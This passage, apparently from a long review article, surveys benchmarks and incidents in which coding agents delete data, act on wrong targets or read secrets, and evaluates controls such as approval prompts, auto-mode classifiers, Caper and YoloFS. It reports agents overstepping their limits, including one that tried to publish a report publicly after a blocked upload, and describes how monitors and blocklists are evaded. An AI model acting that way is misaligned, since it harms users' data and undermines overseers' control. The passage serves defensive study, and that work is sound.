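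Models differ widely around that average. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions, so its estimate is zero. The replication supports the claim that a shared database can lead to this kind of loss. It can't show what happened in Jason Lemkin's session, because the researchers did not have Replit's logs and tested current models.

Across all 108 replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The table shows harm rates in the incident sessions.

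| Replications | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 17% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |

Harm rates varied widely between replications, so the 18% average is not the chance of any particular mistake. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none of them did in 51. In reruns of 15 replications with GPT-5.6-luna, many of the results were close to all or nothing. The model deleted files through links in 30 of 30 sessions, the same kind of mistake as in the 48,000-file loss on Windows. It never deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which Kiro reportedly did. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation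 in harm, while differences between models explained 2%. A team may therefore learn more by examining its own setup than by comparing models.

The agents rarely showed signs of recognizing that they were doing damage. The researchers had a language model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard. The agent's own text never identified the hazard before the agent acted.

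The paper's most prominent figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. In the main runs, about half of the replications produced any harm. The rest of the 89% came from trying older or weaker models, giving agents more turns, or changing the replication to match the report more closely. These changes are reasonable for testing whether a report is believable, but they make the 89% weaker evidence about current models, because some of the reproduced harms came from mistakes that the five main models no longer made.

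Newer models may do better still. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on 63 of the replications, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set. In most of the missing replications, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so the comparison leaves out some hazards.

How someone builds a replication also affects the result. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the originals, the two versions had the same outcome, harm or no harm, in only 6 of the 11. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 incident sessions for the rebuilt versions and 11 of 33 for the originals, so the averages are probably more reliable than the result for any single incident.

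### Nine of ten replications without harm

Most of these experiments used a simple harness the researchers wrote. For ten replications of destructive actions, they also ran two shipped products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, unattended and with approval prompts off.

Neither product caused any harm in nine of the ten replications, including those of the Replit deletion, the Terraform deletion at DataTalks.Club, a merge past a failing check and the public screenshots. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission because of the code freeze. In the tenth replication, which involved iCloud documents whose local copies were empty, both products copied the empty files and deleted the originals in every session.

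This is good evidence that current agents can avoid some well-known disasters even without supervision. But each product had only three sessions per incident, and a mistake that happens one time in ten would usually not show up in three sessions. Even if we pool the nine harmless replications into 27 sessions, a true harm rate of up to about 12% would be consistent with seeing none.

The low rates seem to come mainly from GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 being good at these particular cases, and Codex and Claude Code themselves may contribute little. In the researchers' simple harness, GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, the same as in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 30, one more than in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither product uses, caused harm in four of the ten replications in that harness.

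Agents also showed restraint in a smaller experiment. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports on Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode working in five repositories under three sets of conditions. In the tests for destructive actions, the agents made no successful destructive calls in the 15 runs under the first set of conditions, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 20%. They asked for confirmation in 8 to 11 of the 15 runs under each set.

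### When the instruction does not identify the target

Ji and colleagues tested what agents do when a harmless request leaves something out. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a test deployment. Each task has 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system. The files, tools and correct action stay the same, so any change in behavior comes from the wording.

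The researchers tested five combinations of harness and model with approval prompts off. They counted a run as an overstep if the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than the task required. The five combinations overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The range in the paper's abstract is higher, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted. For example, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in 48.4% of runs and overstepped in 27.0%, so it overstepped in 55.8% of the runs in which it acted.

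Both ways of counting are legitimate. The lower figures are better for estimating how often such a prompt leads to trouble, because stopping to check is often the right response to a vague request. The higher figures measure how unreliable an agent's actions are once it decides to go ahead.

The clarity of the target mattered most. When the prompt fully identified the object, agents hit a wrong target in 9.6% of the runs in which they acted. That rate rose to 75.1% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one" when several objects fit. Vagueness about the action mattered less, apparently because an agent can often work out the action if it knows the object. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

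These rates would be too high as estimates for everyday work. Only a quarter of the wordings fully identify the target, and a person who writes "delete the old one" has often just been discussing it with the agent. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are well behind the strongest models now available. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that people might disagree about the minimum scope for some tasks. Still, users can easily remove the kind of ambiguity that agents handled worst by giving the exact name of the branch, database or server.

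### Would a pull request show these changes?

UnderspecBench measures whether an agent oversteps, but not whether anyone would catch it in review, and Ji and colleagues did not sort the tasks by whether review would catch an overstep. The table below does, based on the task names and where software teams normally keep each kind of setting, so a few tasks could reasonably go in another column.

| Area | A pull request would show it | Depends on whether the team keeps the setting in git | A pull request would not show it | Example task |
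|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and project boards | 1 | 0 | 7 | Close issues |
| Branches, tags and local git state | 1 | 0 | 7 | Delete a remote branch |
| Dependencies and project configuration | 7 | 0 | 0 | Remove an unused package |
| Build folders and caches | 0 | 0 | 8 | Clear a build cache |
| Test settings and reports | 4 | 0 | 4 | Add a check before each commit |
| CI and releases | 0 | 4 | 4 | Disable a workflow |
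| Stored packages and data | 0 | 2 | 5 | Delete a test package |
| Deployment and traffic | 0 | 5 | 3 | Send more traffic to a new version |
| Infrastructure and monitoring | 0 | 4 | 3 | Silence an alert |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 41 | |

A pull request would show the change in only 13 of the 69 tasks. In another 15, whether it would depends on the team. For example, some teams keep their traffic rules in git and deploy from there, while others change them with a command. Even when the rules are in git, an agent whose login has enough permissions could change them directly.

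Many of the 41 tasks that a pull request would not show are low risk. For example, few people would mind if an agent cleared the wrong build cache. But agents exceeded the proper scope most often in deployment and traffic (59.8% of runs) and in infrastructure and monitoring (77.2%), where a change can affect every user of a service. The 77.2% figure is rough because the paper is inconsistent about whether that area has three tasks or seven.

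In the other seven areas, the rate ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Of these seven, dependencies and project configuration had the highest rate, and it was the only area where a pull request would show every change. Code review is therefore useful there, but it offers little protection in the two areas with the highest rates overall.

### Clear requests with unstated limits

An agent can overstep even when the request is fairly clear. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a folder tidied. The folder contains two junk files, two project files and `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials along with the junk.

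Overeager-Bench counts a run as overeager if the agent makes a change that the request did not authorize or reads a sensitive file without permission. Many prompts in a benchmark like this would tell the agent exactly what it was allowed to do, which could hide overeager behavior. Each of the 76 scenarios therefore has two versions, one that states the permitted scope and one that does not.

Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% without it. When Claude Code ran Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.9% with the statement and 15.8% without it.

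The effect is probably much smaller in general. The researchers picked these 76 scenarios by hand. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, where the length of the request, the number of distracting files and other features also varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Telling an agent which files it may touch still seems worthwhile, since it takes only one sentence.

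In a follow-up, *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for more of these failures. They ran each of four harnesses with each of five models 500 times, and the agents overstepped in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across harness-model pairs.

SNARE uses early results to choose later tests, so it runs more of the scenarios in which a given agent has already overstepped. It also adds mild pressure to the prompts or files. SNARE therefore reports 19.51% as an elicitation rate, which measures how often its method can provoke overstepping, not how often agents overstep in normal work.

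The two benchmarks differ sharply on which harness is safer. With Sonnet 4.6, the open-source harness OpenHands overstepped in 1.1% of runs in Overeager-Bench, the lowest rate of the four harnesses, but in 42.8% of runs in SNARE, the highest. Claude Code overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Overeager-Bench and 19.6% in SNARE. SNARE's scoring probably explains part of the difference, because it also counts any run in which the number of files changes unexpectedly, even if the user would have been happy with the result. A harness that leaves extra files behind would score badly without necessarily being more dangerous.

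Both papers conclude that the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another benchmark, also found that the design of an agent and its tools affects how often the agent crosses a boundary. The general point is plausible, since a harness determines how easily an agent can stop and ask. But the reversal for OpenHands makes these rankings a poor basis for choosing a harness.

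### From an experiment to an ordinary session

The experiments give such different rates partly because they count different things and use different kinds of task.

| Experiment | What the tasks contained | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI, simple harness | A hazard from a reported incident | The harm in the report | 18% to 33%, by model |
| ROGUE-AI, shipped products | Ten of those hazards, all involving destructive actions | The harm in the report | 10% for each product, all from one hazard |
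| UnderspecBench | Mostly unclear targets | A wrong target or too broad an action | 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs |
| Overeager-Bench | Limits that the user often had not stated | An unauthorized change or a sensitive read | 0.2% to 27.7%, by harness and model |
| SNARE | Similar tasks, with added pressure and a focus on those that caused trouble | The same, plus any unexpected new or missing file | 4.8% to 57.2%, by harness and model |

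ROGUE-AI has the strictest standard for what counts as overstepping, because a run counts only if it ends in the reported harm. An agent could read a password file it didn't need and still pass. In SNARE, one unexpected temporary file is enough for an agent to fail.

None of these rates includes the chance of meeting the hazard. In ordinary work, the chance of harm in a session is roughly the chance that the session contains a hazard multiplied by the chance that the agent causes harm when it does. ROGUE-AI estimates only the second number. Suppose that one session in 1,000 contained such a hazard and that agents caused harm in 25% of those. One session in 4,000 would then be harmful, and most developers would never see one. Across 400,000 sessions, about the number in Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, there would be 100 harmful sessions.

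The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true rate must vary widely between teams. If a project's test command can reach the production database, nearly every session carries that risk, because agents run tests constantly. A developer doesn't need better statistics to find this risk, because checking which database the tests use takes only a few minutes.

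## Which extra controls are needed, and where?

Running tests against a throwaway database removes the risk to real data, so that step needs no further supervision. Other hazards can't be removed because an agent has to edit files, run unfamiliar scripts and log in to outside services to do its work. For those, a team can require approval before an action, keep a way to undo it, limit what the agent's credentials allow, or warn the agent.

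### Approval prompts

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers who use coding agents now have to approve the actions an agent takes while it works, as well as review the code it writes. An approval prompt can stop an action before it has any effect, but only if the developer considers the request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a harmful command. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

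The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. But the drop during a session fits the accounts of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so a system that requires approval for every risky action can be less safe than one that requires it less often.

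In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node script, which can do almost anything.

### A classifier in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode sends most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic describes three steps:

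1. File reads, searches and actions covered by the user's narrower rules go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it more carefully and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent or planted text to manipulate it into approving an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

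Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

How well it works depends heavily on the test. The last row below comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic published the others.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
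|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 31.9% of those the classifier checked |

The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push.

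The 81.0% figure is much higher because the tasks left the target or the level of risk unclear. It also counts actions that never reached the classifier. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did check.

Anthropic exempts project edits because people can review them through version control. That is reasonable for tracked files, but not for an ignored `.env` file or a developer's uncommitted work that the agent overwrites. When the usual command was unavailable, agents in the independent test also edited files that recorded a system's state, so an edit could do the same damage as a command.

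The independent test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. It now receives the repository's git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether a push is going to a public repository. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A check like this might have prevented many of the screenshot leaks.

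*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could still delete the ignored receipts folder.

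These systems are probably safer than prompts that people approve out of habit, but they are not strong enough to be the only protection for a production database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer.

### Showing the effects of a command

A classifier that reads only the command has the same problem as a person, because the text of `make clean` doesn't show what it will delete. *Shall We Approve?*, from October 2026, tested a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding on it.

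Caper first saves a snapshot of the agent's container. It then runs the command with the network off and records file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

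The main experiment had 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command but safe code inside the tool.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | None |
| The request, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
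| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model could usually tell harmful tasks from harmless ones when it had the observed effects. Without them, it kept harm down partly by blocking most of the harmless tasks too, and people tend to turn off a control that keeps interrupting legitimate work.

In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command would also have dropped three tables, and the report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

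The study used language models as approvers, so it doesn't directly show that people would decide better. The model's quality also matters. Showing a weaker approver the observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rate of harm fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with Caper. The best existing system, auto mode, had a rate of 14.8%, though this test used an OpenAI model as its classifier. Agents safely completed fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval. Caper also added about half a second of sandbox time for each allowed command, in addition to the time the model took to decide.

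Caper can preview only what happens inside the container. If a command needs a live remote database, Caper can record the attempt to connect but not what the command would have done there. A malicious tool could also detect the preview and wait until later to do harm, which the study didn't test.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent handling email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

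| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

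Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to confirm this. People took about twice as long with the better prompts as with the short description, and found them more demanding.

Developers would probably do worse in real use. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert. A developer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one. Detailed prompts therefore make most sense for a few actions with lasting effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could also show whether an action is recoverable.

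### Staging and snapshots

A team can allow more mistakes if it can reverse them. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 reports, has three main features:

- Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them.
- Snapshots let the agent see which files each command changed and return to an earlier state.
- Progressive permission lets the user set access rules while the agent works, so nobody has to write a complete policy in advance.

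Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the goal, so the agents left them in place, but staging still gave the user a chance to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the success rate was 99%, the same as without YoloFS, and users had to respond to fewer prompts.

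Staging suits the losses that git can't repair because it covers ignored files and uncommitted edits. It also doesn't depend on recognizing a dangerous command. One review at the end is easier to take seriously than hundreds of prompts, though a user could still accept a long list of changes without reading it. YoloFS slows file operations very little, but it is a Linux file system, so it would not have run directly on the Windows machine where an agent deleted 48,000 files.

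The agents did less well in the *Shall We Approve?* tests. With YoloFS, they undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. Of the 36 runs where the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The comparison seems to leave out the user's final review, which is central to how YoloFS works, but it does suggest that a team shouldn't rely on the agent to find and reverse its own mistakes.

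Restoring files from a snapshot can't protect secrets or remote systems. It doesn't reverse the exposure of a password the agent has read, and a laptop's snapshot can't recover a cloud database deleted from the provider's servers. In these cases, protection has to come from limits on the agent's credentials or from the provider.

### Credentials, delayed deletion and backups

A scoped credential limits which systems a program can reach and what it can do there. Teams need to check both limits, because a provider may offer only the first, as Railway apparently did.

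A short-lived credential expires after a set time or when a task ends, so an agent that finds an expired token in an unrelated file can't use it. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues a temporary token for each part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. Short-lived credentials require a service to issue new tokens, and a long unattended session may stop if renewal needs a person. Expiry also does little to prevent misuse of a token that is still valid.

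Production should have its own account, which the agent's everyday login cannot use. Wang and colleagues recommend this and also recommend having a person approve destructive commands. If a developer needs an agent to investigate a live problem, a read-only login is often enough. Salomon and colleagues advise testing every affected setup after a change to confirm that the database denies the operation or requires approval. A team can do this safely with a disposable table. Separate accounts slow down urgent repairs, and developers who have already turned off prompts to save time may look for a way around the accounts too.

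Some agents need the power to delete things. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, makes their mistakes reversible for a while. The provider has to store the data for longer, and a company that must erase customer records promptly may need an exception. A delay on deleting a volume doesn't protect the tables inside it from `DROP TABLE`, which removes data without deleting the volume.

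An independent backup covers that case, as long as the agent's login can't delete it. The team pays for storage and restore tests, and if it has to restore, it loses anything added since the last copy. Backups and delayed deletion don't help after a leak.

### Four kinds of defense in ROGUE-AI

Wang and colleagues reran about half of their incident replications with defenses taken from the original reports or the companies' fixes. For some, they also wrote an adaptive variant, which changes the hazard or attack to get around the defense. The table combines sessions from all five models and covers every type of agent in the project.

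| Defense | Example | Sessions with harm | With an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | A rule in the agent's prompt | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | A list of allowed destinations, a scoped credential or a spending cap | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves only what the task asked for | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
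| Data-flow tracking | A rule that stops private data from reaching an outside address | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each defense ran on a different set of incidents, so these results aren't a fair ranking. Instructions also worked much better for some models than for others. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions under that defense.

Tool-layer checks mostly failed when they matched the form of an action and the variant changed only the form. Rashidi cites a study with a similar result, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Tool-layer checks also include scoped credentials, such as a read-only database login, which don't have this weakness.

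How well a check works can depend heavily on what it compares. In one replication, an MCP tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at each call.

Confirmation worked perfectly because the simulated user never got tired and knew what the task allowed. Real people would do much worse, as Anthropic's testers did. Confirmation also appeared to reduce task completion more than any other defense. GPT-5.6-luna completed its task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defense. The size of the reduction is uncertain because there were few sessions with confirmation and the two groups contained different tasks.

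Data-flow tracking records where information came from and checks where it is going. In these tests, it stopped the harm and let most tasks finish. Hossain and colleagues tested a related system that follows data from one file to another. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and, when allowed to block actions, reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. This approach suits leaks better than deletions, because an agent can empty the wrong table without sending any private data.

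### Warnings that name the consequence

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a warning could prevent harm without blocking anything. They added the warning after every tool output in the replications that each model had failed most often, where harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions.

| What the researchers added | Sessions with harm, by model |
|---|---|
| A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard | 83% to 98% |
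| A note that stated the hazard only | 58% to 82% |
| A note that stated the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit replication, the kind of note that worked was one informing the agent that the tests drop the production database. Repeating an existing rule in the user's message reduced harm much less, leaving it at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe command also had little effect unless the command was named in the task, in which case harm fell to between 17% and 60%.

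Someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning about it, and a team that knows its tests use the production database should change the database setting instead. Warnings are more useful where the hazard has to remain, or where a tool can detect it automatically. For example, a migration tool could warn that it is about to empty a database containing 22 tables.

A warning also leaves the decision to the agent. When the researchers replayed the harmful step in 208 sessions, the agent kept choosing it in 42 of them, even with a warning directly beforehand. Most of those 42 sessions involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

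### Is ordinary least privilege enough?

Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. Amazon relied on this principle when it attributed the Kiro outage to a role with too many permissions. On this view, companies should apply the rules they already have for employees and scripts to coding agents.

The four production database losses support this argument, because separate credentials would have prevented them. Even Salomon and colleagues, who want a new way to track agents' excess access, mostly recommend familiar remedies such as read-only logins.

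The strongest evidence that least privilege is not enough comes from actions that an agent needs permission to take. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that none of those on access control dealt with agents exceeding their task during harmless requests. In the file study, more than half of the harmful cases happened inside the project, where the agent had to be able to write. Write permission for a folder covers both old build files and the only copy of the receipts. In the iCloud replication, both Codex and Claude Code destroyed documents that the user had asked them to move, and least privilege could not have prevented the loss without also preventing the move.

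Salomon and colleagues argue instead that agents use the same excess permission for different actions from one task to the next. That permission might lead to a deleted table in one session and a leaked credential in another, so blocking one command doesn't remove the risk. They are right, as the DataTalks.Club cleanup showed, but their argument seems to support stricter least privilege.

Agents make unused permissions more dangerous. A developer may keep a powerful token for years without thinking to use it on an unrelated problem, but an agent that runs into a login error may search for one, as Anthropic has also seen. Access that seemed harmless when only people could use it may need review before an agent runs on the same machine.

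In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) argues that controls should be ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, because one unpredictable model can't be trusted to check another. In a study of public repositories, fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission limits, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. Madatha calls this comparison indicative, since it rests on only 31 confirmed declarations. Teams may also set limits elsewhere.

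The test results support only part of that argument. Lists of forbidden commands are deterministic but still easy to get around, while Caper uses a model and prevented about two-thirds of the harm on the broader benchmark. What a control checks seems to matter at least as much as whether it is deterministic. For a production database, a fixed limit such as a read-only login should come first, because even a good classifier sometimes misses harmful actions. A model's judgment is more useful inside the project, where a deletion may or may not be acceptable depending on what the user asked for.

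### Controls by action

The table covers the actions in the payment session and several from the reported incidents. It applies where the main branch already requires review and passing tests. "A setting" means changing something in a tool or service the team already uses, and "a new control" means adding a tool.

| Action | What is needed | Recommended step |
|---|---|---|
| Edit source code or a test | Existing checks suffice | Have a person review changes to expected results |
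| Fetch public documentation | Existing checks suffice if the agent has no access to secrets | Otherwise limit outgoing connections |
| Merge or push to the main branch | A setting | Apply branch protection to the agent's login and don't let that login change the rules |
| Edit the CI configuration | A setting | Require a code owner's approval and keep secrets out of jobs that run before it |
| Install a package | A setting | Block install scripts by default and keep valuable credentials off the machine |
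| Run tests | A setting | Use a throwaway database and remove the production password |
| Read a password file | A setting | Keep production secrets elsewhere and block the agent's access to the file |
| Push a branch or publish a file | A setting | Use a token limited to approved repositories that can't create public ones |
| Migrate a production database | A setting | Run the migration through a protected deployment job and keep an independent backup |
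| Change or delete live infrastructure | A setting, where the provider offers one | Use a separate production account with deletion protection or delayed deletion |
| Create paid cloud resources | A setting | Set a budget alert and limit what the login can create |
| Delete ignored files or discard uncommitted work | A new control | Add staging, or snapshots that the agent can't delete |
| Run an unfamiliar script or build command | A new control | Preview its effects in a sandbox before keeping the changes |
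| Send private data to an outside service as part of a task | A new control | Track where the data came from and block destinations the user hasn't allowed |
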